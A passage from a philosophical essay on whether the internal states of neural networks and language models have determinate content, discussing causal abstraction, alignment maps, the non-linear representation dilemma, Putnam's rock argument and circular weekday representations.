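To conclude that the network has no determinate concepts, the sceptic must assume that its states have content only if there is one correct list of separate carriers, one for each content. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the best defence of something like this assumption in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, though they were writing about beliefs.

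They argue that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other, or both, so each must be able to produce the inference without the other playing a part.

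Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with four hidden units to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It succeeded, and also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen. Every answer depended on many of the same weights, and no part of the network corresponded to any one sentence. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the weights differed throughout. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one sentence played a part in an answer. They argue that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them, but they take no position on whether it does.

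This is a serious argument, because saying that a network used a concept on some occasion does seem to imply that the concept could have gone unused. Ramsey and colleagues consider the reply that a network might store each sentence separately in a way nobody has noticed. They admit that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but leave it to critics to show that it is likely. The stable features of GPT-2 are some evidence of separate parts that aren't obvious from the neurons, although they are parts of temporary states, not of stored memories.

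Ramsey and colleagues would object to that last point, because they deny that a pattern of activity could be a belief. They argue that people keep thousands of beliefs while thinking about none of them, but a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the relevant input. They also deny that a belief could be a lasting disposition to produce a pattern, because in a network like theirs the dispositions all depend on the same weights and can't act separately. Both objections are about stored beliefs. The sceptic's conclusion is about what a state represents while the network is using it, and a pattern can represent something even if it doesn't last.

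In the Clouseau example, too, his beliefs about the hotel need only be able to affect his inference separately from his beliefs about the train, which is a weaker requirement than one correct list. If a network represented the two sets of beliefs in different planes, a researcher could change one without changing the other, even if each plane could be divided into axes in many ways.

Ramsey and colleagues accept that their network has information about all sixteen sentences, and describe it as encoding them "collectively or holistically". On their account, such a network can encode a sentence without a separate carrier for it, but it lacks beliefs as common sense understands them. The sceptic goes further and assumes that a network needs separate carriers to have any content at all. The wind network is a counterexample to that premise.

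### What the sceptic can keep

In a case like the wind, there may be no fact about which directions are the vehicles. If the states fit both dictionaries equally well and no later part of the network treats either set of directions separately, the only definite vehicle is the plane as a whole. Questions that depend on choosing one dictionary then have no answer, such as whether "east" and "north" together produced the forecast or "tilted east" produced it alone.

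The same could be true of some claims about language models, such as that a model has a single concept of Einstein rather than a combination of concepts for scientists, Germany and fame, or that it has nine concepts for coloured shapes rather than six. Evidence about how later layers use the states might settle these questions. Agreement between two autoencoders of the same size wouldn't settle them, because the sparsity penalty alone could lead both to learn the nine combinations.

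Differences between dictionaries can also undermine some safety claims. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another run might find such a feature, or the information might be spread over several features with other names. Researchers can test whether the model's states carry information about deception, and whether the model uses it, without a complete list of features.

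## Recodings that fit any algorithm to any network

Rotations, stretches and reorderings are linear, but the compensation rule holds for any invertible function, linear or not, as long as the next layer begins by undoing it. The harbour network from the previous section could store the wind as a speed and an angle instead of an eastward and a northward speed. The wind (3, 4) would become 5 metres per second at 53 degrees, and the wave forecast would stay the same.

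This gives the sceptic a stronger argument. Coordinates are free, so we may recode a network's states by any invertible function. For any algorithm, some recoding makes it fit the network. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm the network runs or what its states represent. The second step is close to a theorem, so this is the hardest of the sceptic's arguments to answer. But the full argument is a reconstruction, since the researchers who proved the theorem draw a narrower conclusion about one interpretability method.

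### What survives every smooth recoding

Let f be the function that maps one layer's state to the next layer's. If we recode the first layer by p and the second by q, the function becomes q∘f∘p⁻¹. Anyone who thinks interpretability should be coordinate-free has to ask what stays the same under all such recodings.

Near a single state, f behaves like a matrix J, which gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. Smooth recodings multiply J on both sides by invertible matrices, and can turn it into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. If a layer of 512 numbers affects the next layer only through 22 combinations of them, that bottleneck exists in every coordinate system, but the pattern of strong and weak connections depends on the coordinates.

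Over larger regions, smooth invertible recodings also preserve topology. For example, the states that lead to one particular next state might form a closed loop, and no such recoding can turn a loop into a line. A function on five symbols is a simpler case, where relabelling doesn't change how many symbols share each output. If three share one output and two share another, no relabelling can make four share one and leave the fifth with its own.

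This gives little basis for an account of a network. Even sparsity stops being informative, because some choice of coordinates makes every layer's function sparse. The obvious response is to look for a reason to allow fewer recodings. The structure of the data might be one reason, since an arbitrary recoding would scramble the relation between neighbouring pixels. Robustness might be another. If a tiny change in a network's weights completely changes the coordinates that make it look simple, those coordinates probably reveal little about the network.

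None of this is yet a reason to think that content is indeterminate. The equation c′(Qh) = c(h) holds for a curved Q as well as for a rotation, so each recoded state keeps its original reading. The problem arises when an analyst searches among the recodings for one that makes a preferred algorithm fit.

### Swapping one variable at a time

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the two must respond alike to interventions. An example is the task from the first section, judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The psychologists' algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair match and 0 otherwise, computes B₂ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

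Suppose both pairs match in one input, the base, and only the second pair matches in another, the source. The answer for the base is "yes". An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base but gives B₁ its value from the source, which is 0. B₂ is still 1, so the answer becomes "no". If some part of a network holds B₁, copying that part's state from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to "no". Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many choices of base and source, in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

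In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). They are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so swapping these two neurons swaps B₁. Trained networks are seldom so tidy, and researchers usually recode the layer first with an invertible function φ, the alignment map:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base and for the source.
2. In the base's code, replace the coordinates assigned to B₁ with the source's.
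3. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the rest of the network run on the result.

A method called distributed alignment search learns φ by training it to make the swaps succeed. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations, and the match described in the first section used one. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear.

### The theorem and its trick

What happens without that restriction is the subject of work by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention succeed, provided that:

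1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
2. different inputs produce different states in every layer;
3. in every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
5. the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet the second before training, when their weights are random. They concede that the third can fail, because some language models have last layers too narrow for every word to be a possible top choice.

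A toy network illustrates the proof. SD stands for an input whose first pair are the same and whose second pair are different, and SS, DS and DD follow the same pattern. The network's state has two coordinates, and the network outputs "yes" whenever the first coordinate is positive.

| Input | State | Answer | Code chosen by the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | (1, 0) | yes | (1, 1) |
| SD | (−1, 0) | no | (2, 2) |
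| DS | (−2, 0) | no | (3, 3) |
| DD | (2, 0) | yes | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate of the code identifies the input on its own. The analyst assigns the first coordinate to B₁, so that 1 and 2 mean the first pair match and 3 and 4 mean they don't. Swapping that coordinate between two inputs gives a mixed code such as (2, 1), which no input produces. Because φ doesn't yet link this code to any state, the analyst can link it to whichever unused state gives the desired answer.

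One of the two algorithms is the psychologists'. The other computes the complete answer in a single step, stores it in a variable and outputs it, so a swap should always produce the source's answer.

| Base | Source | Mixed code | Answer needed for the psychologists' algorithm | Answer needed for the single-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | SD | (2, 1) | yes | no |
| SS | DS | (3, 1) | no | no |
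| SD | DD | (4, 2) | yes | yes |
| DD | SS | (1, 4) | no | yes |

An analyst who favours the first algorithm links (2, 1) to the state (3, 0), where the network outputs "yes", while one who favours the second links it to (−3, 0), where the network outputs "no". Each analyst can link all twelve mixed codes this way and get perfect interchange accuracy from the same network.

The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. Only countably many states ever occur, so φ can give each of them a different real number in every coordinate. The mixed codes are also countable, and uncountably many unused states lead to each answer, so the analyst never runs out of states to assign to them. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to carry earlier variables forward, and then extend φ to the rest of the space. As in Newman's objection, the analyst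 builds the match they claim to find. Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples.

### Learning the maps

Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks on the equality task and compared three kinds of alignment map. One picked out single neurons, another rotated the layer, and the third was an invertible neural network. With rotations, interchange accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work, so the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With invertible networks, the most flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers had depended on the choice of map.

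The flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent in untrained networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps came to score as high.

The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they can't do the task. But an untrained model still has different states for different sentences, and for each name, some possible states produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can work out the sentence's pattern from the state and then pick a state that produces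 the right name. When a model that can't do the task passes the test, the map seems to be doing the task.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly before, during and after this. Maps with one or two layers fitted it only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own performance. So training changes something that simple maps can detect. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too may compute part of the task.

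Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Interchange accuracy was low, although a model that tracked who gave what to whom should work the same way whatever the names are.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. They advise researchers to use only linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They don't conclude that a network has no determinate algorithm or that its states have no content.

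### Many explanations without any recoding

A network can also have many explanations when nobody bends or rotates anything. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is. They then tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

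As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only the smaller sub-networks. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

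Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This seems too strict. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0 as true, the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as true, it computes AND. Both readings are correct about the neuron, and a later neuron that responds only to activity above 1 depends on the AND value. Similarly, two sub-networks that can each do the job alone may be backups for each other. However, some of the thousands of explanations must be rivals, because they differ on which intermediate result the output depends on.

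The paper leaves open whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and predict the same motions. Someone who wants an explanation only for prediction and control may not mind having several. The paper's experiments show that the usual tests don't select one explanation, which is an underdetermination claim. More demanding tests might do better, and the paper suggests requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

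### A circuit with an idle part

Geiger and colleagues know the theorem and accept what it implies about implementation. Their reasons are easiest to see in a small example, the psychologists' algorithm built as a circuit with four binary inputs.

A second circuit has the same inputs and output but works differently inside. D₁ compares the first pair. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

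| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ and output | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair match, so it equals B₂. If we recode (D₁, D₂) as (D₁, whether D₁ equals D₂), we get (B₁, B₂), and the recoding is invertible. On a liberal definition, the second circuit therefore implements the first.

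This starts to look strange when we intervene on the circuits. When the first pair differ and the second pair match, the answer is "no". In the first circuit, setting B₁ to 1 changes the answer to "yes". In the second circuit, setting D₁ to 1 doesn't change the answer, because nothing depends on D₁. To imitate the first circuit's change, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ to compare only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues allow such rewiring because the operations combine just as ordinary interventions do. For example, we can change B₁ and B₂ in either order with the same result.

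By Harding's second condition, D₁ doesn't represent the sameness of the first pair for this task, since deleting it would never affect the answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle is instead something more abstract, which we have to think of in terms of the whole operation of fixing one part and rewiring another, and that the circuit then meets the condition. This stretches the idea of a vehicle a long way, because an operation that a researcher could perform isn't a state that the circuit is in while it works.

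Their main point survives this objection because it concerns explanation. They would call the second circuit an implementation but wouldn't expect that label to explain much. A child who can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces may be using the psychologists' algorithm. If so, she should manage pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down, since the rest of the procedure is the same. We would have no reason to expect this if D₂ were a memorised list of sixteen cases. So a good explanation must predict behaviour on new inputs, and only some alignment maps give explanations that do. The maps that failed on new names did not, but Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

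They are also somewhat reassured that the maps the theorem guarantees were hard to learn. This was the case for one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and computes everything else in one step. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. But the maps were not hard to learn for the untrained Pythia models.

### What a rock computes

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before neural networks were widespread. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states according to a table. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before replying to it. A rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can label its states during the seven minutes after noon s₁ to s₇, one for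 each minute. Now take an automaton that alternates between A and B. Let A be "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B be "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". From 12:00 to 12:07 the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to reject that view of the mind.

Chalmers replied that a table of states also specifies what would have happened under other conditions. If a passing truck had shaken the rock at 12:03, the rock might not have reached the next state on the list. The table may also include transitions that this particular run never used, and Putnam's mapping ignores them. But Chalmers found that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet both objections. The clock is a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and the dial is a part that stays at whatever setting it has.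 Each dial setting can be mapped to a run of the automaton from a different starting state. With enough settings, every transition has a physical counterpart, so the object implements every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter account, in which the automaton's states have components and each component must correspond to a part of the physical system. The networks in the theorem avoid the rock's failings, because they take inputs and their responses match the algorithm's under every swap. Whether they meet Chalmers's requirement depends on what counts as a part, since the parts used in the proof are coordinates of φ(h), each of which may depend on every neuron. If only neurons and groups of neurons count, the proof's construction doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does the rotation that revealed the equality algorithm in a trained network. If any coordinate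 of any recoding counts, the requirement excludes almost nothing.

The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in one respect. Its fifth condition requires that the network already solve the task, so the theorem can't show that a rock does arithmetic. It leaves open how the network gets from input to output. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that even theories that avoid Putnam's conclusion allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

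### Ruling out recodings

The usual restriction is linearity. This is reasonable because most parts of a network begin by taking weighted sums, so a property that a weighted sum can recover is available to them in one step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds linear maps of limited size into its definition of a representation. But some networks seem to use other codes, which a strict linearity rule would miss. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the direction.

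Linearity also lets in too much. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider an absurd rule of grammar on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows it. Still, suppose a model's state is (g, n), where g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model writes a plural verb if n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for each. The linear alignment map (g, n) → (g, n − 2g) then does this:

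| | State | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "man" (base) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| "woman" (source) | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| "man" with the first coordinate from "woman" | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

After the swap, n is 3 and the model writes a plural verb, as the absurd rule requires. The opposite swap gives n = −5 and a singular verb. The connection between gender and the number of the verb comes from the −2 in the map, not from anything in the model.

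Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps of this kind in Pythia-1B, and a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had proposed that the model adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should turn 91 into 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model seems not to need them, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also prove that under stricter conditions even a pure rotation can find such a feature.

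We can also restrict the maps more gradually, by limiting their complexity. The untrained networks serve as a control. If a family of maps can fit an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing, its success with a trained network is poor evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm. By this standard, the eight-layer maps give almost no evidence about the language models, while linear maps give some. But the control doesn't determine how much complexity is too much, and researchers who train probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. The simplest explanation also isn't always the right one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

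The third option is to allow only natural states as vehicles, which would exclude "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Chalmers doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish natural states from unnatural ones, but we need an objective distinction if having a mind is an objective matter. Lewis's reply to Putnam about reference depends on the same kind of distinction.

### Where the reading comes from

The sceptic's conclusion follows only if all these recodings support equally good claims about content. The best defence of this premise starts from the idea that causal claims are about what would happen under interventions. Each alignment map in the theorem correctly predicts the result of every intervention it describes and gives an analyst complete control over the output. Geiger and colleagues say that such an implementation looks "impeccable" on a minimal version of this view. If a state's content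 depends only on its causal role, and every map gives it a good causal role, asking which role is the real one may look like asking for a hidden fact that could make no difference.

The toy network shows what is wrong with this. Its two analysts agree about the result of every intervention on the network itself, including that it outputs "yes" in the state (3, 0) and "no" in (−3, 0). They differ only about which of these edits to describe as "giving SS the B-variable of SD", and they stipulated the answer when they linked the mixed code to a state. Neither map can show what happens when the network's own variable changes, because neither analyst found such a variable.

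The same function φ can thus be used in two ways. As a coordinate change, it translates the states and their existing interpretation into new coordinates. As an alignment map, it labels some coordinates of φ(h) as a variable from an algorithm and defines what it means to change those coordinates alone. The second use adds a claim about the network, and the freedom to change coordinates doesn't make that claim true. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

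Harding's conditions also separate good maps from bad ones. An untrained Pythia model has information about the order of the names, but it doesn't use that information to choose the right name, because it doesn't choose the right name at all. So the claim about content is false even though the map to the algorithm is perfect. The corresponding claim about the trained model is better supported, and would be more so if it predicted the model's answers for new names. The recodings therefore don't all support equally good claims, and we can reject the premise without saying exactly which recodings are admissible.

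This doesn't tell us what to do when several maps are simple, predict new cases equally well and involve only parts that the network uses. Better experiments may resolve some of these disagreements. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) compares two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Two explanations of a network may likewise seem indistinguishable only because researchers haven't tried the intervention that would distinguish them.

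If no principled restriction exists even when all the evidence is in, the sceptic is right that there is no fact about which of several algorithms a network uses to get from question to answer. On theories that give intermediate states their content through their place in an algorithm, contents such as "the first pair match" would also be indeterminate, at least where the algorithms conflict. Where they don't conflict, the network might implement them all, and its states would have several contents rather than none. In either case, the contents of inputs and outputs would stay determinate, because the maps hold them fixed.

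Because linear maps followed the language model's performance so closely, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to believe that the model encodes the relevant information linearly. They say they can't formally justify this intuition.

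## Weekdays on a circle: three uses of one rotation

The sceptic can also argue from a much simpler recoding than those in the previous section. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in order. If we rotate the circle by a seventh of a turn, Monday's point lands where Tuesday's was. The sceptic infers that the rotation has changed what the points mean, and that because anyone is free to rotate the circle, there is no fact about whether a given point means Monday or Tuesday.

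This argument is also a reconstruction, since the researchers who study these circles use them to explain what models do. It is more tempting here than it was for plurality because the week has the same kind of symmetry as the circle. Renaming each day as the next keeps the week in order, just as rotating the circle keeps its points in order.

### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped features whose directions were similar and looked at the part of each state that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

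They then asked three models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

To test whether the two better models use their circles, Engels and colleagues intervened on the state for the day's name:

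1. They took the five directions along which these states varied most and trained a linear probe to send each state to its day's place on a circle. If Monday is day 0, day a belongs at (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).
2. They replaced the state's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the state to its average over all the questions.
3. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer towards the answer for the new day.

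In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole state with one from a question about that other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the question. Engels and colleagues also tried positions that no question produces, at 100 angles and various distances from the centre. The results for Mistral suggest the angle encodes the day.

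### Addition by rotation

A circle suits this kind of arithmetic because it wraps round. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a clock, on which the hour after 12 is 1. The clearest case comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, who trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They worked out its method from the weights:

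1. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b into a point at the angle w(a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights give every candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With seven numbers instead of 113, and w = 2π/7, the numbers 2 and 6 lie at 103 and 309 degrees. These angles add up to about 411 degrees, which is the same direction as 51 degrees, where the number 1 lies. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.62 for 0 and 2, −0.22 for 3 and 6, and −0.90 for 4 and 5.

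With 113 numbers on one such circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is nearly the same. The transformer used five circles, with w equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. Sums of this kind accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing all the others cut its loss by 70 per cent.

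Other networks use other frequencies. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the choice of frequency varies with the random seed and lists predicting it as an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to a "lottery ticket" mechanism in which, roughly, a frequency that starts with an advantage in the random weights comes to dominate. Some networks may not use this method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism.

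### One rotation, three results

A network could answer weekday questions in the same way, placing Monday at 0 degrees on a circle, Tuesday at about 51, and so on. Adding d days rotates the point by d/7 of a circle, and the output weights select the day in the resulting direction. Let R be the rotation by 2π/7. We can apply R to the states and the weights that read them, to the states alone, or only to our interpretation of the states.

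| | State for the word "Monday" | Answer to "Two days from Monday is" | What the state represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0° | Wednesday | Monday |
| Rotate the states and their readers | 51° | Wednesday | Monday |
| Rotate the states only | 51° | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Change nothing, but read every point as the next day | 0° | Wednesday | Tuesday, on the new reading |

Rotating the states and their readers together is an ordinary coordinate change, and every answer stays the same.

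Rotating only the states is an intervention that makes the network answer as if the day were one later. Engels and colleagues did something close to this, one question at a time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did it gradually in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the states for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved the state along it. The model's most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they instead moved the state in a straight line across the circle, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

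The table lists the state as representing Tuesday after this intervention because the components that read it treat it as Tuesday. A causal theorist could object that it represents Monday, since the word "Monday" now produces it. For a single edited question, it seems better to say that the researcher has made the network mistake Monday for Tuesday. The objection would be stronger if the network ran in this condition for years. The difficulty arises because what produces the state no longer matches what reads it, and rotating both together avoids this mismatch.

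Changing only the interpretation leaves every number in the network unchanged, so it is the only one of the three uses that gives a rival account of the same states. If the words keep their meanings, this account is strange because the network would make two mistakes that cancel out for every day and every duration. For example, it would represent Tuesday when given the word "Monday", then give Wednesday as the day two days after Tuesday. To avoid this, the sceptic has to reinterpret the words too. If "Monday" means Tuesday and "Wednesday" means Thursday, "Two days from Monday is Wednesday" is still true.

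### Counting the rival assignments

The number of reinterpretations that fit depends on which relations we include in the target. We can number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and count the automorphisms of four structures:

- If the only relation is being neighbours, there are 14. Monday can go to any of the seven days, Tuesday can then go to either side of it, and the other days have to follow.
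- If the relation is "next day", Tuesday has only one place to go, so there are 7.
- If the relation is addition modulo 7, there are 6. Because 0 + 0 = 0, the number 0 has to stay where it is. If 1 goes to k, then 2, which is 1 + 1, goes to 2k, and every number a goes to ka. The multiplier k can be anything from 1 to 6.
- If we include both addition and multiplication, there is 1. Because 1 × 1 = 1, k × k must equal k, so k is 1 and nothing moves.

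Here are some examples, with all results taken modulo 7:

| Reassignment | Preserves neighbours | Preserves "next day" | Preserves addition | Preserves addition and multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a becomes a + 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| a becomes −a | yes | no | yes | no |
| a becomes 2a | no | no | yes | no |
| a stays the same | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Shifting every number by one turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 3 = 4, which is false because the sum goes up by two while the stated answer goes up by only one. Doubling every number in the same equation gives 2 + 4 = 6, which is true. But doubling turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 4 × 6 = 5, since 12 is 5 modulo 7, and this is false because 24 is 3 modulo 7.

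A shift breaks addition but works for questions about weekdays, because these add a duration to a day rather than one day to another. If we shift the days and leave the durations alone, the answer moves by the same amount as the starting day. These questions therefore allow 7 assignments. If the sceptic may reinterpret the durations too, there are 42, from seven choices for "Monday" and six for "one day". One of them keeps Monday fixed and reverses the week. "Two days" then means five days and "Wednesday" means Saturday, which is five days after Monday.

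Addition modulo 113 allows 112 assignments of numbers to symbols, one for each multiplier from 1 to 112. As *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes, these multipliers form a cyclic group under multiplication. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a random 30 per cent of the addition table, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol. As with random games of Othello, the data don't determine which symbol stands for which number, except for the symbol for 0.

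These multipliers also relate the different frequencies. A circle with frequency k places the number a where a circle with frequency 1 places ka. With seven numbers, frequency 2 gives the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. So two networks can arrange the same numbers in different orders and both add correctly. The circle of fifths in music is a similar rearrangement that orders the twelve notes in steps of seven semitones. According to *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), this circle emerges in vectors for chords because of a symmetry in how music uses chords.

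### Moving points and moving days

To conclude that a rotation leaves the content unsettled, the sceptic has to assume that permuting the vehicles and permuting their contents are the same operation. The best defence of this premise is an equation. If c assigns a day to each point, and n takes each day to the next one, then

c(Rh) = n(c(h)).

On the left, we rotate the point and read it in the old way. On the right, we leave the point alone and read it as the next day. Monday's point gives Tuesday either way, and the two sides agree for every other day. A structural theorist could add that this agreement is part of what makes the circle a good representation of the week, so it would be odd to insist that the two operations differ.

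But the equation compares only the labels. Its left side describes an altered network, which outputs "Thursday" for the question in the table, while its right side describes the original network, which outputs "Wednesday". Rotating both the states and the readers is a third case, because the rotated point still represents Monday.

Each kind of operation can also occur without the other. Doubling the numbers gives a rival assignment for addition modulo 7, but no rotation or reflection of the circle at frequency 1 produces it, because doubling separates neighbouring days. We can also rotate the circle by 20 degrees and adjust the readers without changing any answer, but this rotation doesn't correspond to any permutation of the seven days.

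The sceptic could reply that if the points between Monday and Tuesday represent times of day, 20 degrees corresponds to a little over nine hours. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a day's state towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea further in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the state equally far in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

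Gupta and colleagues also moved the state round the circle at layer 2. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, but caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably such flat regions identify the states a model naturally uses. Still, their results on time of day are strong evidence against reading 20 degrees as nine hours.

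The real circle isn't perfectly regular either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between neighbouring days range from 44 to 60 degrees, so a turn of 51.4 degrees can miss the next day's average position by up to 8 degrees. The symmetry of the week itself is exact, because every day has exactly one next day.

### Fixing the points

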